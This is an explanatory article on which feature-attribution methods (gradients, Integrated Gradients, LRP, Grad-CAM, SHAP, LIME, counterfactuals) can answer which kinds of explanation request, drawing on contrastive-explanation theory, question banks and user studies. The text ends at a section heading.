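# Which Feature-Attribution Methods Can Answer Which Explanation Requests

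## Attribution scores, explanation requests and contrast

Feature attribution methods explain what a machine-learning model did with a particular input. An attribution method takes the model, the input and one of the model's outputs, and gives each input feature an attribution score, which estimates how much that feature contributed to the output. A feature might be a pixel, a word or a column in a table of loan applications. People who want a decision explained usually ask why the model chose one label when they expected another, or what an applicant would have to change to get the loan. They seldom ask for a list of contributions. Whether attribution scores can help with an explanation request depends on what the scores measure and what the person is asking.

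### What the scores measure

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists have found out about explanation, imagines one that sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies, using features such as the number of legs, eyes and wings. A typical neural classifier first gives each class a raw score, the logit, which can be any number. A formula named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

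$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$. If a picture gets logits of 4 for spider, 3 for beetle and 0 for both bee and fly, the probabilities are about 71%, 26%, 1% and 1%. Adding 10 to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged. Only the gaps between logits affect the decision, but the standard attribution methods are applied to one logit at a time.

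A local attribution concerns a single input, not the model's general habits. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as a vector of signed contributions to one number $f(x)$, which for a classifier with several classes is the logit of one target class. A positive score means that the feature pushed that logit up, a negative score that it pushed it down. Up or down from where? The methods in their survey all need a reference point, the baseline, with which to compare the input. Common choices are an input of all zeros, the average of the data, a blurred copy of the picture, or a whole sample of training examples. Most of these methods also aim at completeness, meaning that the scores $\phi_i$ add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline $x'$:

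$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The choice of baseline can change the scores substantially. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and the input (1, 1), for which the output is 1. They apply Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from baseline to input. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets ½, since the product is 0 if either feature is 0. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature is the same in the baseline and the input, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both pairs of scores add up to 1 and are correct, but they answer different comparison questions about the same prediction.

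Methods differ in how they compute attribution scores. Saliency methods use gradients (how fast the output changes as a feature changes) or relevance that they pass back through the network. Perturbation methods remove or alter features and record how the output changes. Surrogate methods fit a simple model, such as a linear formula or a small tree, to the original model's outputs and derive the explanation from the simple model.

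### The hidden "rather than"

Miller shows that the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" is incomplete because it doesn't specify an alternative. The questioner may want to know why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth, rather than Michael, opened it. "Because she was hot" answers the first question well, but it is a poor answer if the questioner wants to know why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, because being hot is an equally good reason to do that. The right answer depends on the alternative, even though Elizabeth's motives are the same in each case.

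The philosopher Peter Lipton supplied the vocabulary for contrastive explanations, which answer questions of the form "why P rather than Q?" The fact, P, is what happened, and the foil, Q, is what the questioner compares it with, an alternative that did not happen. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton used foils to show how two people can explain the same event differently without either being wrong. A peasant blames a famine in India on the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for failing to stock food. The drought explains why there was famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why there was famine in India rather than in other countries.

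Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, apply the idea to classifiers, where the fact is the class the model predicted and the foil is some other class. In their everyday example, Elmo drinks water because he is thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

Researchers disagree about how many why-questions contain a foil. The psychologist Denis Hilton, whom *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes with approval, holds that all of them do. Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, says only that many do, and that people often leave the contrast unspoken because the context makes it obvious. Miller also reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber dissent, holding that some questions are about a plain fact. In their view, people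 ask these out of curiosity, to see how something fits into the world, and ask contrastive questions when something has surprised them. A study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, which Miller describes, gives the contrastive view some support. People asked to explain why a robot belonged to a category picked out the features that set it apart from other categories, while people asked only to describe the robots listed more features overall. For classifiers, Lipton's weaker claim is enough, because somebody who challenges a label usually has another label in mind.

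Miller, following Lipton, thinks "not-P" is a bad default when a request leaves out the foil, because answering "why P rather than not-P?" means giving all the causes of P. The *Policy-Aware* framework uses this default in its own example, which asks why the vehicle took road A rather than not taking road A. In Lipton's example of a car belching black smoke, a full account of why it is smoking would include many of the things that make it run at all, and an owner who removed one of those might just stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally narrows the answer to the fault.

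### Lipton's Difference Condition

In *Contrastive Explanation*, Lipton proposes the Difference Condition to determine which causes answer a question with a foil. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q" (as quoted by Miller), meaning a cause of P together with the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q.

Suppose Smith had syphilis and developed paresis, a partial paralysis that syphilis can cause, while Jones did not develop paresis. P is Smith's paresis, Q is paresis in Jones, and not-Q is Jones's not having it. If Jones never had syphilis, Smith's syphilis explains the contrast, because it is a cause of P and nothing in Jones's history corresponds to it. But if we compare Smith with Doe, who also had syphilis but did not develop paresis, Smith's syphilis does not explain why Smith developed paresis and Doe did not.

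Lipton arrived at the condition after rejecting two other accounts. The first, the exclusion model, explains why P rather than Q by explaining P and then noting that P ruled out Q. On this model, an explanation of why Johnson won a race rather than Christie would also explain why Johnson won rather than Williams. But the track's high altitude may explain the win over Christie and not the win over Williams, if Williams is also a high-altitude specialist. The second account, from David Lewis, cites a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. For example, Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. His wish to be near good friends does not explain the choice, since he had friends at both. Lipton objects that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, Monash's invitation would still pass the test, because it would not have been a cause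 of his going to Oxford, but it would not explain why he chose Monash.

*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) formalizes Lipton's idea in logic. Each explanation gives what accounts for P, what accounts for Q, and the context they share. If the question is why one animal is a cat and another a dog, "cannot fly" belongs in the shared context because it is true of both.

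Lipton admits that the condition is unfinished. He has no general rule for what counts as a "corresponding" event, and the condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. When the mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls, there is only one thermometer. He also leaves open how to handle several differences that work against each other. A classifier raises both difficulties, because there is one picture, two competing classes and perhaps thousands of features, some favouring one class and some the other. The natural way to apply the condition is to look for features that raise the logit of P more than they raise the logit of Q, and signed scores at least let us weigh one feature against another. But the condition requires causes, and Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a reference distribution, which are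 causal effects only under assumptions that people rarely state.

### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A contrastive explanation compares two outputs for the same input, for example by giving the reasons a model classified a picture as a spider rather than a beetle. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input for which the model would give a different output, such as a version of the picture that it would classify as a beetle.

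Contrastive and counterfactual explanations can differ even for the same picture and the same two classes. Suppose the spider logit is 3 points above the beetle logit, and the eight legs account for 2 of those points. The legs are then the main reason the model labels the picture a spider rather than a beetle. But if removing two legs takes away only those 2 points, the spider logit is still 1 point higher and the label stays the same. A counterfactual explanation would have to change something else as well, such as the eyes.

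The literature uses "contrastive" and "counterfactual" inconsistently. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) notes that authors often treat the two terms as synonyms, although they are not. Some of the confusion is old. Miller points out that philosophers of causation use "counterfactual" for the imagined case in which a cause is missing, while other authors use it for the foil, which is an imagined outcome. Machine learning papers also swap the terms. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) starts from the question "why this prediction and not that one?" and defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of feature values to give up so that the prediction no longer has to hold. *ReasonX* (2026) uses "contrastive" for similar inputs with a different prediction, to avoid confusion with counterfactuals in statistics. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty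 Decomposition* (2025) defines a contrastive explanation as the minimal changes that would alter a decision, under the heading "Counterfactual explanations".

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, also distinguish contrastive from counterfactual explanations, but they define the terms differently. They define a contrastive explanation as a smallest set of features for which some change of values alters the prediction. A counterfactual explanation also specifies the new values, and guarantees the altered prediction even if some of the remaining features vary. Both concern changes to the input, so both are counterfactual by the definitions above.

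The two ideas are related, since Geibinger and colleagues prove that one version of their Lipton-style problem, applied to a fully specified input, yields exactly a smallest set of changes. But readers who see the word "contrastive" in a paper on explainable AI must check the definition to know which question the method addresses.

### One output at a time

A standard attribution breaks down one output. It answers "why P?", or more exactly "why is the logit of P this high compared with its value at the baseline?" Suppose the arthropod classifier labels a picture a fly, and the six legs get the highest score. The score may be accurate, since having six legs does count towards being a fly. But a user who expected a beetle learns nothing from it, because beetles also have six legs, and the legs may have raised the beetle logit just as much. Flies and beetles differ only in their eyes in Miller's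 table of arthropods, where a fly has five and a beetle has two. The scores for the fly logit cannot show this difference because they were computed without the beetle logit. Offering them as an answer to "why fly rather than beetle?" relies on the exclusion model, which explains P and assumes that this also explains why the output was not Q.

The baseline supplies a second input, but the user is asking about a second output. Even with a picture of a beetle as the baseline, the scores would still divide up only the fly logit. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation has some foil, including the output of two popular methods, LIME, which fits a linear surrogate, and SHAP, which divides credit among features by a rule from game theory. They identify LIME's foil with the whole collection of altered inputs to which the method fits its linear formula. For a text classifier, many of those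 inputs are not even natural language. This stretches the word "foil" to cover inputs as well as outputs, but a user still would not think of making the comparison built into the scores.

Giving one explanation for fly and another for beetle is also not enough. Miller criticizes much earlier work for answering contrastive questions with two complete explanations, which leaves people to find the difference themselves. With attribution scores, the obvious remedy is to subtract one list from the other, but this works only for some methods. Someone who asks what would have to change needs a different kind of explanation, because a list of contributions to the present logit doesn't include a changed input.

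## Working out what is asked and which methods can answer it

The choice of a method should depend on what the person asking wants to know, but people often choose one because it is popular. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) includes a survey of 43 people who work on explainable AI or interpretability. More than half (56%) had used feature attribution. When asked why they chose their methods, 47% said the method was popular, and 21% said they had not known which one to choose. Several research groups have tried to make the choice easier by listing the questions people ask about models and matching each with methods that can answer it.

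### The question bank

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a "question bank" on which much later work builds. Six of its nine categories concern the way a model behaves. Suppose a bank's model sorts loan applications into "approve", "refer to a member of staff" and "reject", and it refers one applicant. The six requests might then be:

- how: How does the model decide in general?
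- why: Why did it refer my application?
- why not: Why didn't it approve my application?
- what if: What would happen if I asked for a smaller loan?
- how to be that: What would I have to change to get approval?
- how to still be this: What could change without altering the result?

The other three categories cover the training data, the model's performance and the use of its output.

Liao and colleagues started with the methods and then identified the questions they answer. They used surveys of the technical literature to list the forms an explanation can take, then compared that list with question types that Lim and Dey had collected from users of context-aware software, which adapts to its user's surroundings. They took "how", "why", "why not" and "what if" from Lim and Dey's set, and added "how to be that" and "how to still be this" because some existing methods answered questions the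 set did not include. Four other experts reviewed the resulting table.

The researchers then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM, using the questions as prompts. The interviews produced 170 questions that users of the practitioners' products ask or might ask, and 124 of these fitted the existing categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product and sorted the rest into five new kinds, such as questions about how the system changes over time.

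This is their table, without its references to particular algorithms:

| What it explains | Method | What the user gets | Requests it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Global feature importance | The weights of the features the model uses | How |
| The whole model | Decision tree approximation | A simple tree that approximates the model | How, why, why not, what if |
| The whole model | Rule extraction | If-then rules that approximate the model | How, why, why not, what if |
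| One prediction | Local feature importance and saliency | How this input's features contribute to the prediction | Why |
| One prediction | Local rules or trees | The rules or tree path that guarantee the prediction | Why, how to still be this |
| Changes to the input | Feature influence or relevance | How the prediction changes as a feature changes | What if, how to be that, how to still be this |
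| Changes to the input | Contrastive or counterfactual features | Features that would change the prediction if altered, absent or present | Why, why not, how to be that |
| Examples | Prototypical or representative examples | Similar cases with the same prediction | Why, how to still be this |
| Examples | Counterfactual example | A slightly different case with a different prediction | Why, why not, how to be that |

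The last column lists both each method's main use and requests it can meet only sometimes. For example, a decision tree that approximates the whole model may not cover a particular applicant, and then it cannot explain that applicant's result.

The fourth row covers feature attribution for a single input, including saliency, perturbation and linear surrogate methods. Liao and colleagues say it answers only "why" requests. (The "feature influence" methods two rows down have a similar name, but they plot the output as a feature varies and do not assign scores.) The practitioners' complaints are consistent with this. They often ranked "why" and "why not" as the most important requests, and they struggled to find any method for "why not". Some who worked with text models said that highlighting the words behind a prediction did not explain an error. A practitioner who worked on a tool for managing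 sales stock said LIME might attribute poor sales to a boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have changed the prediction, which is a "what if" request.

For "why not", the table recommends counterfactual features and counterfactual examples, from which a user has to infer why the model preferred one class to another. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, revised the mapping but kept these recommendations. They admit that the difference between "why not" and "how to be that" can be subtle. In their account, people ask "why not" when a prediction surprises them and they want to compare it with the outcome they expected, and "how to be that" when they want a better outcome and need to know the smallest changes, or the changes they can make, to get it. Yet Liao and Varshney recommend largely the same methods for both requests. Neither version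 of the table includes applying an attribution method to the margin, the gap between the two classes' logits, which would explain the comparison without changing the input.

### One class or a contrast, a class or a group

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) allows for that option. It uses two axes to classify the questions that a saliency map (a picture with the attribution scores overlaid as colours) might answer. The first axis separates questions about a single outcome ("why husky?") from contrasts ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The second separates questions about a class from questions about a group of classes ("why dog?"). The axes are independent, so a user can also ask "why husky and not other dogs?"

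An ordinary saliency map does not show which of these questions it answers, and users may assume the wrong one. In an example from Elisha and colleagues, a map that highlights fur texture may help explain why the model chose husky over shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why it saw a dog rather than a cat.

A small calculation shows how far the answers can diverge. Suppose a picture gets logits of 4 for husky, 2 for shih-tzu and 1 for tabby cat, and these are the only classes. The model has no logit for "dog", but we can add up the probabilities of the dog classes:

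$$p_{\text{dog}} = p_{\text{husky}} + p_{\text{shih-tzu}} = \frac{e^4 + e^2}{e^4 + e^2 + e^1} \approx 96\%$$

Suppose that covering the muzzle lowers both dog logits by 2 and leaves the cat logit unchanged. The probability of "dog" falls to about 76%, so the muzzle is part of the answer to "why dog?" The husky logit falls from 4 to 2, so the muzzle is also part of the answer to "why husky?" But the margin between husky and shih-tzu stays at 2, so the muzzle is not part of the answer to "why husky and not shih-tzu?" A method that explains only the husky logit would still highlight the muzzle.

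Most measures of a saliency map's quality track the score of one class as pixels are removed, so they can't assess explanations of contrasts or groups. Elisha and colleagues therefore devised four new measures for these and tested them on ten methods. However, their two axes cover only requests about the input as it is, which excludes "what if" and "how to be that" requests.

### What people take the scores to answer

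Users may read more into attribution scores than the question bank allows. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) gave 32 people without technical knowledge of AI a set of cards, each showing a different form of explanation. Participants imagined using an AI system to price a house, check their risk of diabetes, judge a self-driving car or prepare for an exam on birds. For each purpose, such as deciding whether to trust the system or improving the predicted outcome, they picked the cards they would find most useful. They chose feature attribution in 143 of 248 cases.

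All the participants understood attributions immediately and took them as answers to both "how" and "why". They used the scores sensibly when they compared the system's priorities with their own to see whether they agreed with its reasoning. They ran into trouble when they used the scores to decide how to improve an outcome. One participant saw that body weight had a higher score than exercise in the diabetes prediction and decided to change what she ate instead of going to the gym every day. But a high score for body weight does not show how much her predicted risk would fall if she lost a few kilos, let alone whether her real risk would fall. Another planned to concentrate on blood sugar because it scored higher than calorie intake, ignoring the link between the two.

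The counterfactual example card was a better answer for this purpose. It showed two cases with different predictions and highlighted the features that differed. One participant called it the only card that showed her how to raise the price of her house. But some participants could not tell it apart from an attribution, since both cards highlighted features. A designer who shows attributions to people seeking a better outcome should therefore expect them to treat the scores as advice.

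Legal experts were harder to please. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, studied what such experts expect under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. Nine experts completed a questionnaire about an imaginary bank whose model refuses credit to high-risk applicants, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. They had used Liao and Varshney's mapping to select the explanations:

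| Explanation | What it shows | Requests it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | Each feature's average contribution over many applicants | How |
| Local SHAP | Each feature's contribution for one applicant | Why |
| DiCE | Several changed applications that would succeed | Why not, how to be that |
| LORE | One rule for the actual decision and one for the opposite decision | Why not, how to be that, how to still be this |

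Every expert saw global SHAP and two of the other three. They generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. Global SHAP left out the customer's own case. A small majority thought local SHAP gave too little information about the reasons for the decision, and the experts were evenly split on whether it would help a customer contest the refusal. Most agreed that it did not help in checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. DiCE did slightly better on contesting, but one expert said it might make a customer happy without helping anyone assess the risk of discrimination.

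In the interviews, the experts asked for plain-language text next to the plots, and some wanted global and local information together. Two argued strongly for a justification, meaning reasons to think the decision was legally right, in addition to an account of how the model reached it. One pointed out that most of the explanations lacked the arguments a person would want to make. A request for justification is a different kind of request, because the model computes a risk score, not whether using that score is lawful.

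Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four types of explanation by purpose. Diagnostic explanations expose a model's inner mechanisms, explications make its output understandable, and expectation explanations help people form stable generalizations about it. Role explanations justify the use of a model by placing it in its social context, which is close to what the lawyers wanted. An attribution method can contribute to the first three types, but its scores cannot justify a bank's lending policy.

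One method may also not be enough even when the question is about the model. Chari and colleagues built a formal vocabulary in *Explanation Ontology* (2020) that links types of explanation, including contrastive and counterfactual ones, to users' goals. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024), a later account of this work, notes that a single explanation can depend on the output of several methods, and that users need additional context to understand it. A loan applicant might need the reasons for the referral, a feasible change that would lead to approval and a note on what "existing credit" means.

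### Whether the matches hold

All these mappings rest on expert judgement, and researchers have seldom tested them. Liao and colleagues call their table "perhaps over-simplified". They matched the methods with the questions before conducting their interviews, in which practitioners spoke on behalf of users. Jin and colleagues object that the study offers no evidence that the methods answer the questions assigned to them. Jin and colleagues' own study doesn't provide that evidence either, because they wrote the contents of the cards by hand as placeholders. It shows what people expect from each form of explanation, and real output might disappoint them. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) reported that nobody had yet evaluated the question bank directly with end users.

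Newer mappings largely agree with the old one. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) pairs counterfactuals with the question of which small, plausible changes would change the prediction. It pairs Anchors, a method that finds a rule sufficient for the prediction, with the question of what can change while the prediction stays the same. But the paper takes most of its questions about outputs from existing literature, so the agreement is weak evidence that the pairings are right.

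*Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes a system of language models that takes a question in everyday language and selects a suitable technique, so users need not know the names of methods. Such a system still needs a correct account of which techniques suit which question. In *CoXQL*, Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2024) measured how well language models translate requests into commands for an explanation system with 31 operations. The best combination of model and prompting produced exactly the intended command for 93.81% of the test questions, compared with 44.25% for a simple search for the most similar known question. These scores measure only translation, and a correct command may still produce an explanation that doesn't answer the question. The command for feature attribution takes an input, a number of top features and a method, but no foil, so a user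 who asked "why P rather than Q?" would get the scores for P, however well the model had interpreted the question.

The GDPR study comes closest to testing the mapping itself, because its experts judged real output from methods that the mapping recommends. It is small, and its results do not separate the content of an explanation from its presentation. An expert who rejects a SHAP plot may be objecting to how it displays the information. Asking people whether they understood an explanation is also an unreliable test. Liao and Varshney describe an experiment with a nutrition recommender in which explanations without useful information produced about as much trust as real ones. A better test would give people a question with a known answer, show each group a different kind of explanation, and count the correct answers.

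Until somebody runs such tests, the mappings are more reliable for ruling methods out than for recommending them. Scores that leave out the foil or the changed input a question is about cannot answer it, whatever a user study finds. Even when an explanation contains the right information, people may not find it or use it well. In another experiment that Liao and Varshney describe, people estimating apartment prices were worse at spotting a model's mistakes when they could see which features it relied on.

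### From a request to a method

People rarely phrase their requests like the questions in the question bank. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) describes a medical tool whose users asked more specific questions about their own workflow. The designers had to translate these questions before sorting them. For attribution methods, it is most useful to translate a request into a question about one number that the model computes.

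An applicant whose loan application the model referred to a member of staff might ask, "Why did it refer me?" This can be restated as a question about a number the model outputs, "why is the logit for 'refer' this high compared with its value at the baseline?" If no such number exists, as with "was this fair to me?", attribution scores can at most supply evidence for an answer that must come from elsewhere. Answering a general question such as "how does it decide?" requires the outputs for many applicants.

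The next step is to find out whether the applicant has a foil in mind. If she expected approval, the number to explain is the margin between "refer" and "approve". This step is easy to overlook in a two-class model, because each class is the other's foil. Softmax probabilities then depend only on the margin, so attributing the margin answers both "why reject?" and "why reject rather than approve?"

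Sometimes the foil is another case, as when the applicant asks why the model referred her but approved her colleague. The number to explain is then the difference between the model's outputs for the two applications, and the colleague's application can serve as the baseline. If the method satisfies completeness, the scores add up to that difference.

We still have to decide whether the question is about this application or an altered one. We can't tell from the wording, because "why didn't it approve me?" can be a request for reasons or for a way to get approval. It usually helps to ask what the person will do with the answer. One of the designers whom Liao and colleagues interviewed worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users wanted to know the reason for a delay because they could do nothing about the weather but might be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call. They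 asked "why" so that they could then ask "what if", and a good system would answer the two questions separately.

Once the question is clear, choosing a family of methods is fairly mechanical. Saliency and perturbation methods produce scores, so they suit questions about the present input. The output of a surrogate method depends on the simple model it fits. A linear formula also gives scores, while a small tree gives rules, which state conditions under which the prediction stays the same. Answering questions about altered inputs requires a method that runs the model on such inputs and reports the results.

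| Request | Quantity to explain | Suitable families | Unsuitable families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why P? | The logit of P, compared with its value at the baseline | Saliency, perturbation and linear surrogate methods, applied to P | Global feature importance |
| Why P rather than Q? | The margin: the logit of P minus the logit of Q | Attribution methods applied to the margin | Attribution methods applied to P alone |
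| Why this group of classes? | The total probability of the classes in the group | Attribution methods applied to that total | Attribution methods applied to one class in the group |
| Why this result for me and that one for her? | The output for one input minus the output for the other | Attribution methods with the other input as the baseline | Attribution methods with an all-zero or average baseline |
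| What if this feature changed? | The output for the altered input | Running the model again; plots of the output as the feature varies | Attribution methods, which score the present input |
| What would have to change to get Q? | The smallest change that gives Q the highest logit | Counterfactual explanation methods | Attribution methods, even when applied to the margin |
| What could change without altering the result? | The range of inputs for which P keeps the highest logit | Local rules, including those from tree surrogates | Saliency, perturbation and linear surrogate methods |
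| How does the model decide in general? | The outputs for many inputs | Global feature importance; trees or rules fitted to the whole model | Attribution scores for a single input |
| Was the decision justified? | None that the model computes | Human or legal review, with explanations as evidence | Any attribution method on its own |

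## How saliency, perturbation and surrogate methods compute their scores

Even attribution methods that suit the same request can give a feature different scores. The product from the earlier baseline example is simple enough to work through by hand with every method:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$$

A model that multiplies its two features outputs 6 for the input (2, 3) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0). The features produce the 6 together, just as a rectangle's width and length produce its area. Dividing the 6 between them therefore requires a rule, and each attribution method is such a rule.

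### Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to a feature:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The user runs the model forwards to get the output, then runs backpropagation to get all the slopes at once. The slope of $x_1 x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, so the scores are (3, 2). They show how fast the output would rise if one feature increased slightly and the other stayed the same. For example, raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 raises the output from 6 to 6.3, a rate of 3 per unit. The gradient involves no baseline, so it doesn't explain why the output is 6. Many saliency maps also drop the sign, so a user can't tell whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the logit.

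Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives gradient times input:

$$\phi_i = x_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying each feature's value by its slope gives scores of 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6. Each score is how far the output would fall if that feature alone dropped to 0 and its slope stayed constant. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that people who work with linear models routinely inspect such products. For the linear model $3x_1 + 2x_2$, which has the same slopes, the scores add up to the output at (2, 3), which is 12. But the slope of $x_1 x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ shrinks as $x_2$ falls, so its scores add up to 12 although its output is only 6.

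The gradient and gradient times input can both be 0 for a feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so both scores are 0. They correctly describe the effect of small changes, but they would mislead somebody who wanted to know why the output is 1 and not 0. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, would also give 0 here unless the noise was large enough to move some copies below $x = 1$.

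### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with flat regions by collecting the slopes along the whole line from the baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

For integrated gradients, the user chooses a baseline and a number of steps. The program places that many evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the input and computes the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature at every point. It then averages each feature's slopes and multiplies the average by the feature's actual value minus its baseline value.

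For the product, the points on the line are $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. The slope for $x_1$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, so its score is 1.5 × 2 = 3. The slope for $x_2$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, so its score is 1 × 3 = 3. The two scores add up to 6. Completeness holds for any baseline, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the change between its two ends. In the flat example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, which averages ½. The distance is 2, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1.

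The scores depend on the number of steps. With one step and a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and colleagues' approximation formula gives gradient times input, or (6, 6). With 20 steps each score is 3.15, and with 300 steps it is 3.01. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is too far off.

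The straight line is also a choice, and other paths can give different scores. Suppose we raise $x_1$ from 0 to 2 while $x_2$ is still 0, and then raise $x_2$ to 3. The output changes only in the second step, so the scores are (0, 6). Raising $x_2$ first gives (6, 0). Both paths satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the straight line because it gives equal scores to features that play identical roles and have the same values, and they argued that no other single path always does so. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove that four other sets of conditions each single out the method within a class of attribution methods. These proofs give a reason to choose the straight line over other paths, but the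 resulting scores describe what happens when every feature moves from its baseline value to its actual value at the same relative speed, and the proofs don't show that a user wants to know this.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and shares it out backwards through the network. The output begins with all the "relevance", 6 in our example, and each neuron passes its share back to the neurons that fed it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the governing principle as conservation: the relevance in every layer should add up to the logit. Each type of layer needs its own rule. For a layer that adds up weighted inputs, a common choice is the ε-rule:

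$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\sum_k z_{kj}\right)} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is neuron $i$'s contribution to neuron $j$, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a neuron with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 8 and −2, it passes back relevances of almost exactly 8 and −2. Relevance usually passes through an activation function such as ReLU unchanged.

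LRP needs a rule for products because our function multiplies its inputs. It also needs one for transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their attention layers calculate how much weight each word should give to every other word, then multiply these weights by "values", the numbers that carry the information. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, divides the relevance of a product equally between the two factors, which gives (3, 3) for $x_1 x_2$. The older CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values, so it would give (0, 6) if $x_1$ were an attention weight and $x_2$ a value.

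The scores therefore show how much of the output the chosen rules assign to each feature, and they can depend on how a network carries out a calculation as well as on the result. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You et al., 2025) demonstrates this with $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, AttnLRP's rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product of the other two, which then splits into 6 and 6. If the network first multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 8 to each feature in both cases, because it uses only the slopes of the function itself.

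*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes LRP as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, so programmers can compute it in one backward pass without coding that pass neuron by neuron. In our example, the modification halves the slopes at the product from (3, 2) to (1.5, 1), and multiplying by the input gives (3, 3) again. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already rewritten the ε-rule in terms of gradients. It follows, as Sarpong and Commey note in their survey, that the ε-rule gives the same scores as gradient times input if the network uses only ReLU activations and has no bias terms, the constants that neurons add to their inputs.

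Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied AttnLRP to errors made by Qwen3 models. They chose it for its faithfulness even though it relaxes strict conservation, so users who need the scores to add up should check the total.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM gives scores to regions of a picture. It applies to convolutional networks, image models whose layers produce grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. The user picks a layer, normally the last convolutional one, and the method computes

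$$L_{(i,j)} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{(i,j)}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{(i,j)}}$$

where $A^k_{(i,j)}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $Z$ is the number of positions. The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average slope of the logit with respect to that map. The method adds up the weighted maps, replaces negative totals with 0 and enlarges the result to the size of the picture.

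We can apply Grad-CAM to $x_1 x_2$ by treating each feature as a map with a single position. The weights are the slopes, 3 and 2, so the score is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. This score is for the position rather than for either feature, and it doesn't match the output of 6. A Grad-CAM map shows the locations of patterns that tend to raise the logit. Because of the final ReLU, it can't show which regions counted against the class. Averaging the slopes can also give weight to a pattern in a place where it had no effect. The variant HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying the value at each position by the slope there, which makes the map less smooth.

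### Erasing one feature

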